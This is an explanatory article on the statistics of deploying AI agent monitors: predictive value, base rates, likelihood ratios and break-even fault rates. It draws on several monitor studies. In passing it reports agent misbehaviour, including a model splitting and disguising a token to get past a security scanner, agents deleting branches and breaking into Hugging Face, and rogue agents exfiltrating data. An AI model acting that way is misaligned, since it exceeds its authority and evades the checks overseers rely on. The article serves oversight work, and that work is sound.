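# Deciding whether to deploy an AI agent monitor when the fault rate in real use is uncertain

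## Monitors, faults and the options a developer has

An AI agent monitor is an automated system that reads an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and raises an alarm when it detects a possible fault. Developers use monitors because agents now work unsupervised for long stretches, and an agent that can delete files or send data can do damage before anyone looks at the result. However, monitors miss some faults and raise some false alarms. Whether a developer gains by running one depends on how often faults occur in real use, but most developers know the fault rate only in test samples they assembled themselves.

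### What a monitor reads and what follows an alarm

An agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by acting. It runs a command or edits a document, looks at the result and chooses its next step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this feedback loop, which can last for dozens or hundreds of steps. Huo and colleagues use the term trajectory for the record of the agent's reasoning, the tools it invoked and what the environment returned. When an agent resolves a reported issue in a software project, the trajectory often exceeds 40 steps. They also explain that checking the final output is not enough, because an agent can fail silently by making a bad early decision whose consequences surface only many steps later. A session is one complete run of an agent on a task, and rates below are per session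 unless another unit is named.

Monitors differ in how much of the trajectory they read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they execute. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes tool outputs because they often contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. OpenAI's monitoring covers far more, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Light classifiers first screen the model's internal activity, then a second model examines conversation,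 reasoning and tool use. For sensitive workloads, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs.

Responses to an alarm vary just as much. In the mildest case, the system logs the alarm and the agent carries on. An alarm may also alert a person. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority security alerts at OpenAI typically reach staff within 15 minutes. Claude Code's classifier blocks the action and prompts the agent to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a whole session, which the user can resume if they judge the alarm false.

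In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tried two other responses. One undid the agent's latest action and let it try again from there, and the other left the action in place and added a warning message. The choice of response largely determines how much harm a false alarm does. In Claude Code a false alarm usually leads to one retry, and Anthropic notes that the same error rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session.

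### What counts as a fault

A fault is whatever the developer wants the monitor to catch, and published studies want very different things.

Vasudev and colleagues labelled each run by its final outcome and counted every failed task as a fault, even a harmless wrong answer to a trivia question. Without a monitor, their three agents failed on 30% to 43% of the questions in HotPotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, and on 84% to 94% of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld.

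Anthropic's classifier instead checks for dangerous actions that the user did not authorise. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. An agent that does this may well complete its task, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion is irreversible.

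A third kind of fault shows up only across several steps. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions and ran into a scanner, which had detected an authentication token. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together at runtime. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a developer would count one faulty session but might count no faulty actions.

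A run can be faulty in one sense and sound in another, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures task success and constraint violations separately. A failure rate of 40% on a question-answering benchmark therefore doesn't help estimate how often a coding agent oversteps its authority. Detecting unauthorised actions also requires somebody to have written down what the agent may do. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," says Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*.

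A monitor that rarely blocks a harmless action can still raise a false alarm in many sessions. Anthropic found that the full classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. If a monitor with that error rate judges 40 harmless actions in a session and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. With 100 actions, it is about 33%. Real figures are probably lower, because a classifier that misreads one command is likely to misread similar ones, which concentrates the errors in fewer sessions. For comparison, the software company Gusto saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, counting both true and false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

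Fault rates change in the same way. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a session has 40 actions, about 4% of sessions contain a dangerous action. Detection rates also change. If a monitor stops 83% of dangerous actions and a session contains two, it will stop at least one 97% of the time but both only 69% of the time. A developer who combines a per-session fault rate with a per-action false-alarm rate will get a meaningless answer.

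### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once the developer has fixed the fault and the unit, every session falls into one of four cells.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty session** | true alarm (TP) | missed fault (FN) |
| **Sound session** | false alarm (FP) | no alarm, rightly (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- The fault rate, or prevalence, is the share of all sessions that contain a fault: π = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
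- The true-positive rate is the share of faulty sessions on which the monitor raises an alarm: TPR = TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound sessions on which it raises an alarm: FPR = FP / (FP + TN).

TPR uses only the top row of the table, and FPR uses only the bottom row. A developer can therefore add sound sessions to a test set without changing the TPR, or add faulty ones without changing the FPR, as long as the new sessions resemble the old. The share of alarms that are true can change in either case because it depends on both rows. Some sources report the false-negative rate, which is 1 − TPR, instead of the TPR.

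Most monitors give each session a score and raise an alarm if it reaches a threshold, which Vasudev and colleagues set at a predicted failure probability of 0.6. Suppose three faulty sessions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor raises alarms on two of the three faulty sessions and neither sound one, so the TPR is 67% and the FPR is zero. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches all three faults but also raises an alarm on one of the two sound sessions, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 50%.

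Anthropic faced the same trade-off in building its classifier, though it adjusted instructions rather than a numerical threshold. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions (a TPR of about 93% per action) and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones (the FPR). Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first stage flagged, cut the FPR to 0.4% but lowered the TPR to 83%.

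AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen faulty session a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. It does not depend on a threshold. The five sessions above form six pairs of one faulty and one sound session, and the faulty session scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Rabanser and colleagues compute the equivalent for an agent's confidence in its own work, as the fraction of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence.

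AUROC does not depend on the fault rate. Replacing each of the two sound sessions with ten copies lowers the fault rate from 60% to 13%, but the total number of pairs and the number ranked correctly both grow tenfold, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing monitors across test sets, but a developer cannot use a high AUROC, such as the 0.94 that Vasudev and colleagues report for their monitor, to estimate how many faults there will be to catch.

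### Four options

A developer can run no monitor at all, as OpenAI did for part of its own work until recently. OpenAI acknowledges that it had concentrated monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. One severe case does not establish a fault rate, but it does show that running no monitor can be the more harmful option.

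A more cautious option is shadow mode, in which the developer runs the monitor on real traffic and records its alarms without acting on them. False alarms then don't disturb anyone, but the monitor can't prevent any harm. The developer pays to run the monitor and learns how many alarms it raises in real use, but someone still has to inspect sessions to find out which alarms were true and which faults the monitor missed.

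The developer can also deploy the monitor and act on its alarms in any of the ways described earlier. This is the only option in which the monitor can prevent harm or its false alarms can spoil good work.

The remaining option is to have people review every session, which needs no monitor but scales badly. At ten minutes each, 10,000 sessions a month would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time staff. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that reviewers need expertise in the agent's field, such as a bank's client onboarding, as well as the ability to sort alerts. They recommend monitoring heavily where the stakes are high and lightly elsewhere, so a company may reasonably choose one option for an agent that checks loan applications and another for one that summarises meetings.

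"No monitor" can mean that nobody checks the agent or that a person approves each action, and the comparison depends on which is meant. Anthropic says its classifier, which has a 17% miss rate, is a substantial improvement over running an agent with no permission checks but arguably a step back from having a user carefully approve every action.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are safe, so that rate alone is little evidence of how careful they are. In a better test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less attentive, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 13.6% figure may well be too low for careful professionals,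 because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer with a live database, and because Anthropic sells the product. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat human approval as a near-perfect alternative. A monitor that catches 90 faults in 100 catches 90 more than no checking, about 76 more than people as inattentive as those testers, and five fewer than a reviewer who catches 95.

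### An invented example

In this invented example, a company's agent completes 10,000 sessions a month, which nobody currently checks. The company has built a monitor that catches 90% of faults and raises an alarm on 5% of fault-free sessions. Each false alarm costs the company $10, each true alarm saves it $500 after review costs, and the monitor costs $0.05 per session to run.

The company measured the two detection rates on a test set of 10,000 sessions, half of them faulty.

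| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty sessions** | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| **Sound sessions** | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | 4,750 | 5,250 | 10,000 |

The monitor's excellent result in this table, 4,500 true alarms against 250 false ones, depends partly on the 50% fault rate in the test set. The company's staff chose that rate because a test set needs plenty of faults to measure how many the monitor catches. Real faults can be hard to collect. Anthropic had only 52 real overreaching actions on which to test its classifier, and it artificially generated 1,000 attempts at data theft. A test set's mix reflects what its makers could gather or produce, while the share of faulty sessions among next month's 10,000 could be 20%, 1% or one in 10,000. The company has to decide whether to deploy the monitor without knowing that share.

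## How many alarms are true when faults are rare

A monitor's positive predictive value (PPV, or precision) is the share of its alarms that are true. This is the probability that a session contains a fault, given that the monitor raised an alarm. PPV depends on the fault rate as well as the TPR and FPR. If faults are rarer in real use than in the test set, a monitor whose alarms were nearly all true in testing may raise mostly false ones.

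### From counts to predictive value

Suppose an agent completes N sessions and a share π of them contain a fault. The monitor raises an alarm on a share TPR of the πN faulty sessions, which gives π·TPR·N true alarms. It also raises an alarm on a share FPR of the (1−π)N sound sessions, which gives (1−π)·FPR·N false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

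This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to alarms. The company in the invented example has a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Its 10,000 monthly sessions would produce these alarms at four different fault rates:

| Fault rate | Faulty sessions | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
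| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The monitor has the same TPR and FPR in every row. As faults become rarer, true alarms fall in proportion, while false alarms level off at about 500 because almost all sessions are sound. At a fault rate of 0.1%, staff would have to open about 57 alarms for each fault they found. The total number of alarms is also a poor guide to how common faults are. It falls only from 585 to 509 between the last two rows, although faults become ten times rarer.

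### The odds form

Dividing the true alarms by the false ones, instead of by all alarms, gives a version that is easier to work with:

odds of a fault after an alarm = π/(1−π) × TPR/FPR

The first factor is the odds of a fault before the alarm. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9/0.05 = 18 for the company's monitor. At a fault rate of 1%, the odds before an alarm are 1 to 99, so the odds after it are 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/(18+99), again 15%. An alarm from this monitor is more likely true than false only if the fault rate exceeds 1 in 19, or about 5.3%.

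The likelihood ratio also shows that lowering this monitor's FPR could raise the PPV more than improving its TPR. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would increase the ratio only from 18 to 20, and the PPV at a 1% fault rate from 15% to 17%. Halving the FPR would double the ratio to 36 and raise the PPV to 27%. Because the TPR cannot exceed 100%, a developer who wants most alarms to be true at a fault rate of one in 1,000 needs an FPR of about 0.1% or less.

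A monitor with a low PPV may still be worth deploying, because a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm. The developer can use the PPV to estimate how many alarms people will have to check for each real fault they find.

### Sessions without an alarm

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of sessions without an alarm that are sound:

NPV = (1−π)(1−FPR) / ((1−π)(1−FPR) + π(1−TPR))

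In the example, the NPV is 90% at a fault rate of 50%, 98.8% at 10%, 99.9% at 1% and 99.99% at 0.1%. The monitor misses one fault in ten at all of these rates. The NPV rises only because a larger share of the sessions is sound to begin with. At a fault rate of 1%, even a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an NPV of 99%.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety model, Qwen3-Guard, that comes close to this extreme. The benchmark has 1,000 completed agent runs, each labelled safe or unsafe, and Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4% of the unsafe ones. On traffic with a 1% fault rate, its NPV would still be about 99%, so a vendor could truthfully report a high NPV for a monitor that misses almost every fault.

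The odds form is a fairer measure than the NPV, which barely shows how much the absence of an alarm reduces the risk of a fault. An absence of alarms multiplies the odds of a fault by (1−TPR)/(1−FPR), which is about 0.105 for the company's monitor. At a fault rate of 1%, about one in 940 sessions without an alarm contains a fault, compared with one in 100 sessions overall.

### The base-rate fallacy

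The probability that an alarm is true depends partly on how common faults are. People often overlook this and conclude that if a monitor catches 90% of faults, an alarm is 90% likely to be true. This is the base-rate fallacy, which means judging a probability by how well the evidence fits while ignoring how common the event is. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel described it in a 1980 paper.

Stefan Axelsson applied the point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a network that logs a million events a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 and had an FPR of one in 100,000 would still raise about ten false alarms a day, for a PPV of 67%. With an FPR of one in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and its PPV would be 2%.

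Developers of agent monitors risk a version of the same mistake when they measure precision on a test set and expect it to hold elsewhere. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large the error can be. Their detector has nothing to do with agents. It looks for economic announcements by checking whether the price of US stock-index futures moves unusually far within two minutes. The advantage of this setting is that official calendars record when announcements really happened, so the researchers could check every detection. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate times:

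| Candidate times | Share with a real announcement | Detections | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank meetings | 100% | 126 | 126 | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 111 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6–16 of the month | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 0.183 |

Someone who had validated the detector on the top two pools would have expected a precision of 0.955 on the third, the mean of the two results. The actual precision was 0.183, and Bayes' rule predicted 0.177.

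Huang and colleagues made this prediction using two numbers that a developer would normally lack: how many announcements the third pool contained and the TPR measured on that same pool. That TPR was about 66%, compared with 90% on the central bank meetings. Knowing the share of real events mattered much more than knowing the exact TPR. Putting 90% into the formula still gives a precision of about 0.23, which is far closer to the truth than 0.955.

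The detector also had an unusually high FPR of 36%, because a programming error made it compare a two-minute price move with a typical one-second move. Validation on the central bank meetings could not have exposed the error, because every candidate there was real and the detector had no opportunity to raise a false alarm. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues compared the faulty detector with a corrected one whose FPR was 0.27%. When 2% of the candidates were real, precision was 5.3% for the faulty detector and 88.2% for the corrected one. By the odds form, their precisions would be about 93% and 99.9% if 82% of candidates were real, and a developer might well consider both good enough.

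### Projecting test results for agent monitors

The same calculation works for published tests of agent monitors. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that go rogue, meaning they depart from the authorised task in ways that cause or risk harm, such as sending out secret data or installing a backdoor. The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs on matching tasks, so the fault rate was 50%. A language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each step and caught 95.4% of the rogue runs, with false alarms on 5.6% of the clean ones. A set of 847 pattern-matching rules caught 86.1% of the rogue runs but raised false alarms on 77.8% of the clean ones.

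On the test set, 94% of the judge's alarms were true. For a fault rate of 8.1%, Felicia and colleagues projected a PPV of about 0.60 for the judge and 0.089 for the rules. The rules' likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so an alarm from them raises the probability of a fault from 8.1% to 8.9%. The judge's ratio of 17 is close to that of the company's monitor, but its PPV also drops quickly as faults become rarer, to about 0.15 at a fault rate of 1% and 0.017 at 0.1%.

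Which of these figures is relevant depends on how often agents go rogue in practice. The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in a larger collection that the researchers assembled (639 of 7,935), not a rate measured in real use. They call it realistic and even conservative, because agents fail much more often on several other benchmarks. But AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks they cite, measures how harmful agents can be, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. Felicia and colleagues also write that genuine rogue events in production are too rare for statistical evaluation, which would suggest a rate well below 8.1%. The projections for 1% and 0.1% therefore deserve at least as much attention as the figure for 8.1%.

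These estimates are also quite uncertain. The judge's FPR of 5.6% comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. At a fault rate of 1%, this uncertainty alone means the PPV could be anywhere from 8% to 27%. Narrowing that range would require more clean runs.

An alarm can also be true for the session as a whole but point at the wrong step. On average, the rules fired five steps before the agent went rogue. Only 23% of their alarms on rogue runs came at the violation or within three steps after it, compared with 89% for the judge. Picking a step at random would have done as well as the rules. The early alarms count as true because the session turned out to be faulty, but a reviewer who opened one when it arrived would find a harmless command and probably dismiss it.

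When a study reports precision but no FPR, you can calculate the likelihood ratio by dividing the odds that an alarm is true by the odds of a fault in the test set. ATBench contains 497 unsafe runs and 503 safe ones, a fault rate of 49.7%. The split is nearly even because Li and colleagues built many of the runs as pairs from the same scenario, with the agent failing in one and behaving safely in the other. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, a model trained to monitor agents, caught 88.9% of the unsafe runs with a precision of 59.2%. The odds that one of its alarms is true are 0.592/0.408, or 1.45, and the odds of a fault in the test set are 0.99, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.5. At a fault rate of 1%, only about 1.5% of its alarms would be true. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score on the benchmark, has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, so about 2.2% of its alarms would be true at that fault rate.

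### Two measured pools of alarms

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, reports precision at a fault rate well below 50%. The fault is false success, in which the agent tells a customer that a refund or booking has gone through but the system's records show that it hasn't. In simulated customer-service sessions, a simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of the agents' messages caught 72% of the false successes when its threshold was set to flag 10% of sessions. Half of its alarms were true.

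The fault rate in the test, π, follows from these numbers. The share of all sessions that are true alarms equals the flag rate times the PPV, and also the fault rate times the TPR. So 0.10 × 0.50 = π × 0.72, and π is about 6.9%. This agrees with Advani's counts of 616 false successes and 8,146 real successes, which give a rate of 7.0%. The comparison leaves out another 1,114 failed sessions in which the agent admitted the failure or its last message was ambiguous. A company monitoring all of its traffic would see those sessions too.

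Advani compares the classifier with a language-model judge that had a precision of 58% at the same flag rate, against the classifier's 50%. But the judge caught only 13% of the false successes, so by the same equation, the fault rate in its test set was about 45%. At a fault rate of 7%, the judge's precision would be around 11%. The high fault rate also limited how many faults the judge could catch, since flagging 10% of sessions when 45% are faulty can catch at most 22% of the faults. Advani's claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many as the judge is therefore probably too generous to the classifier. The classifier still looks better on AUROC, which does not depend on the fault rate, with 0.83 against 0.64 for the best judge.

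The table shows that a monitor's precision in a test is a poor guide to its precision at a fault rate of 1%. It can't be used to rank these monitors, because they look for different faults in different tests.

| Monitor | Tested by | Faults in the test | PPV in the test | Likelihood ratio | PPV at a 1% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Felicia and colleagues | 50% | 94% | 17 | 15% |
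| Pattern rules | Felicia and colleagues | 50% | 53% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Li and colleagues | 49.7% | 69% | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | Li and colleagues | 49.7% | 59% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| False-success classifier | Advani | about 7% | 50% | 13 | 12% |

The classifier has a lower PPV in its test than GPT-5.4 or AgentDoG, but its PPV would be much higher than theirs at a fault rate of 1%.

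In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 510 alarms from four safety monitors and found that 239 were on safe runs. The share of alarms that were false ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% depending on the monitor and the test set. This share is 1 − PPV, although they describe it as a high false-positive rate (FPR). The FPR could be much higher or lower.

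Two of the monitors ran on ATBench, where 30 of 56 and 44 of 76 alarms were false. Their PPVs were 46% and 42%, both below the benchmark's fault rate of 49.7%. Either these monitors did worse than chance, or the runs they checked had a smaller share of faults than the whole benchmark. The other two monitors ran on the test set from *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which contains over 1,000 cases in 12 categories of risk. On that set, 122 of 269 and 43 of 109 alarms were false. Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the TraceSafe runs were unsafe, so readers can't convert these shares to another fault rate.

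Yan and colleagues also ran two of the monitors on a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. On ATBench, 57.9% of the alarms from Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, were false, compared with 26% on Agent-SafetyBench. For AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, the share was 45% on TraceSafe and 9% on Agent-SafetyBench. A higher fault rate on Agent-SafetyBench would produce this pattern, although the monitors may also have been better at telling its safe and unsafe runs apart. Whatever the cause, a single precision figure for either monitor would have misled most of its users.

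### From actions to sessions

These calculations use rates per session, so a developer whose monitor judges single actions has to convert its FPR first. If the monitor raises a false alarm on a harmless action with probability f, and its errors are independent, the FPR over a session of n harmless actions is

FPR = 1 − (1−f)ⁿ

The formula also gives the per-action false alarm rate needed to meet a target FPR. To keep the FPR at 5% over sessions of 40 actions, the company's monitor must raise a false alarm on no more than 0.13% of harmless actions, or about one in 780.

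Assuming that errors are independent gives nearly the highest possible FPR. The FPR would be n times f if no two errors fell in the same session, and just f if the errors were concentrated in a few sessions in which the monitor flagged every action. In the earlier example of 40 actions with f at 0.4%, the formula gave 15%, and these two extremes are 16% and 0.4%. Real monitors fall between them. Sessions also vary in length, so using the average length in the formula slightly overstates the FPR.

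A monitor's PPV can fall as sessions get longer. The runs in StepShield averaged 12.7 steps, so the judge's FPR of 5.6% per run corresponds to about 0.45% per step. If that rate held over sessions of 100 steps, the judge would raise a false alarm in 36% of sound sessions. With an unchanged TPR and a fault rate of 1% per session, its PPV would fall from 15% to under 3%. But the rate per step may not hold. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and guardrails and found that accuracy stayed stable over longer runs and that risk detection improved in later steps, when the monitors had more of the agent's behaviour to judge. Developers whose agents run for hours should measure the FPR on sessions of that length.

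### Checking alarms with a second monitor

One way to raise a low PPV is to have a second monitor check every alarm and dismiss those that look false. Suppose the company adds one with the same TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%, and that the two monitors err independently, so the second is no more likely to be wrong about a session when the first is wrong. Their likelihood ratios then multiply to 18 × 18 = 324. At a fault rate of 1%, the second monitor keeps 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so the PPV rises from 15% to 77%.

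The second monitor also discards some true alarms. The combined TPR is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the number of missed faults per month nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. Claude Code's two-stage classifier has the same tradeoff. Adding more stages increases the number of missed faults further, because later stages can only remove alarms, not recover faults that the first monitor missed.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Both monitors usually read the same record of the session, so a sound session that sets off one is probably more likely to set off the other. If the second monitor upheld half of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 248 would remain beside the 81 true ones, and the PPV would be 25% instead of 77%. A developer has to measure the second monitor on alarms that the first one raised, because results from a random sample of sessions will usually overstate how well it filters them.

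In Yan and colleagues' data, the monitors' own scores hardly separated true alarms from false ones, with an average AUROC of 0.55, so raising the threshold would have discarded similar proportions of both. Having another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reread each run raised the AUROC only to 0.57. A stronger model might do better, since Qwen2.5-7B caught just 9.7% of the unsafe runs in Li and colleagues' test. Yan and colleagues' own method, which learns from a small sample of runs known to be safe, reached 0.62. That helps staff decide which alarms to check first, but it is far from good enough to dismiss alarms automatically.

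How a developer combines the two monitors also matters. Felicia and colleagues tested a combination in which the pattern rules decided every step they could classify with high confidence and passed only the uncertain ones to the language-model judge. It caught 75.9% of rogue runs and raised false alarms on 44.4% of clean ones, much worse than the judge alone on both counts. The rules often made high-confidence errors, and those steps never reached the judge. Sending the judge every alarm from the rules would avoid most of the false alarms, but if the errors were independent, the likelihood ratio would be only about 19, compared with 17 for the judge alone, and the TPR would fall from 95% to 82%.

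## The fault rate above which a monitor is worth deploying

At a fault rate of 1%, only 15% of the alarms in the invented example are true. The monitor may still be worth running, because a true alarm saves the company $500 and a false one costs it $10. A developer can use these two amounts and the cost of running the monitor to calculate the lowest fault rate at which the monitor pays for itself.

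### Deriving the break-even rate

Let b be the net gain from a true alarm, c the loss from a false alarm and k the cost of running the monitor on one session. A session produces a true alarm with probability π·TPR and a false alarm with probability (1−π)·FPR, and the developer pays k every time. The average gain per session is therefore

π·TPR·b − (1−π)·FPR·c − k

The formula gives the gain compared with running the agent without a monitor. It leaves out missed faults because they would do the same harm either way. That stops being true if staff come to trust the monitor and drop other checks.

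At a fault rate of 1%, the company gains about $3.96 per session, or $39,550 a month. The 90 true alarms bring in $45,000, from which it has to subtract $4,950 for 495 false alarms and $500 for running the monitor. At 0.1%, it loses $995 a month. Setting the gain to zero and solving for π gives the break-even fault rate:

π* = (FPR·c + k) / (TPR·b + FPR·c)

The monitor is worth deploying for the company if the fault rate is above 0.55/450.5, or about 0.12%, which is one faulty session in 820. If the rate is lower, deploying the monitor would lose the company a small amount, at most $5,500 a month if the agent never made a mistake.

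The break-even rate is most sensitive to b and the FPR. If a true alarm saved only $50, π* would rise tenfold to 1.2%. With b unchanged, halving the FPR would lower π* to 0.07%, but raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would lower it only to 0.11%. The running cost can also matter. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), language models checked every tool call by security-testing agents, whose runs averaged 49 calls. One of the more expensive set-ups, Claude Opus 4.8 reading the full record, cost $17.64 per 1,000 calls, or about $0.86 a run. At that price, the company's break-even rate would be 0.30%.

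The gain b is usually the hardest of these amounts to estimate. It includes only the harm that the alarm prevents, so an alarm that arrives after the agent has deleted a database may be worth very little.

### The precision a monitor needs

An alarm gains b with probability PPV and loses c otherwise. If the running cost is negligible, the monitor is therefore worth deploying when

PPV > c / (b + c)

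For the company, the cut-off is 10/510, or about 2%. The running cost of $0.05 raises it only to 2.2%. The company can therefore profit from a monitor even if 97 of every 100 alarms are false.

If the company instead required at least half of all alarms to be true, it would leave the monitor off at a fault rate of 1% and forgo $39,550 a month, because the monitor reaches that precision only at fault rates above 5.3%. A 50% minimum is right only if a false alarm costs exactly as much as a true alarm saves. It would be too low if, for example, a false alarm destroyed $1,000 of work and a true one saved $500, since the monitor would then need a precision of 67%.

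A monitor can clear the cut-off without being any good. One that raised alarms at random would have a PPV equal to the fault rate, so at a fault rate of 5% it would pass the company's 2% test. When faults are that common, opening almost any session is worthwhile, so the company should also consider opening all of them.

### Reviewing every session

Suppose that a review finds every fault, that finding a fault is worth the same $500 (b), and that reviewing a sound session costs the same $10 (c) as a false alarm. Reviewing every session then gains π·b − (1−π)·c per session, where π is the fault rate. The table gives the monthly gain over leaving the agent unchecked.

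| Fault rate | Monitor | Review of every session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$995 | −$94,900 |
| 1% | $39,550 | −$49,000 |
| 10% | $445,000 | $410,000 |
| 50% | $2,247,000 | $2,450,000 |

Full review beats the monitor once the faults that the monitor misses are worth more than the reviews it saves. This happens when

π > ((1−FPR)·c − k) / ((1−TPR)·b + (1−FPR)·c)

which is 9.45/59.5, or about 15.9%. So the monitor is the company's best option only between fault rates of 0.12% and 15.9%. Below that range it should leave the agent unchecked, and above it people should read everything.

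The odds form from the previous section explains why there are two limits. A session is worth opening if the odds of a fault in it exceed c/b, which is 0.02. An alarm from the company's monitor multiplies the odds by 18, so if they start below 0.02/18, a session isn't worth opening even after an alarm. The absence of an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.105, so if they start above 0.02/0.105, a session is worth opening even without an alarm. These odds correspond to fault rates of 0.11% and 16%, and the alarm changes what the company should do only between them. This range differs slightly from the earlier limits because it ignores the running cost.

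A weak monitor is the best option over only a narrow range of fault rates. With the company's costs and a monitor that costs nothing to run, the language-model judge that Felicia and colleagues tested would be the best option at fault rates from 0.12% to 29%. Their pattern-matching rules, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would be best only from 1.8% to 3.1%. At the 8.1% fault rate they used for their projections, the rules' PPV of 8.9% is well above the 2% cut-off, but reviewing every run would be better than using the rules.

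Perfect review is an optimistic assumption. If reviewers who had to read all 10,000 sessions found only 90% of the faults, but still recognised every fault behind an alarm, full review would not beat the monitor at any fault rate.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers face nearly the same problem when they judge whether a diagnostic test is worth using. Treating a sick patient does good, treating a healthy one does harm, and the test is never perfect. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), and Vickers and Elkin first applied it to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. The method relies on a quantity called net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines in terms equivalent to

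net benefit = π·TPR − (1−π)·FPR·t/(1−t)

The threshold probability, t, is the lowest probability of disease at which the doctor would treat. A doctor with a threshold of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for every necessary one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives t as the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that loss and the profit from treating a sick one. This is c/(b+c), the PPV cut-off, so t/(1−t) equals c/b, and net benefit is the gain per session before running costs, divided by b. At a fault rate of 1%, the company's monitor has a net benefit of 0.0080, so monitoring 10,000 sessions is worth as much as 80 true alarms with no false ones.

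A developer can calculate net benefit without putting a price on anything. Few people could say what a leaked password costs, but they may know how many false alarms they would check to catch one leak. If they would check up to 50, t is 1/51, or about 2%.

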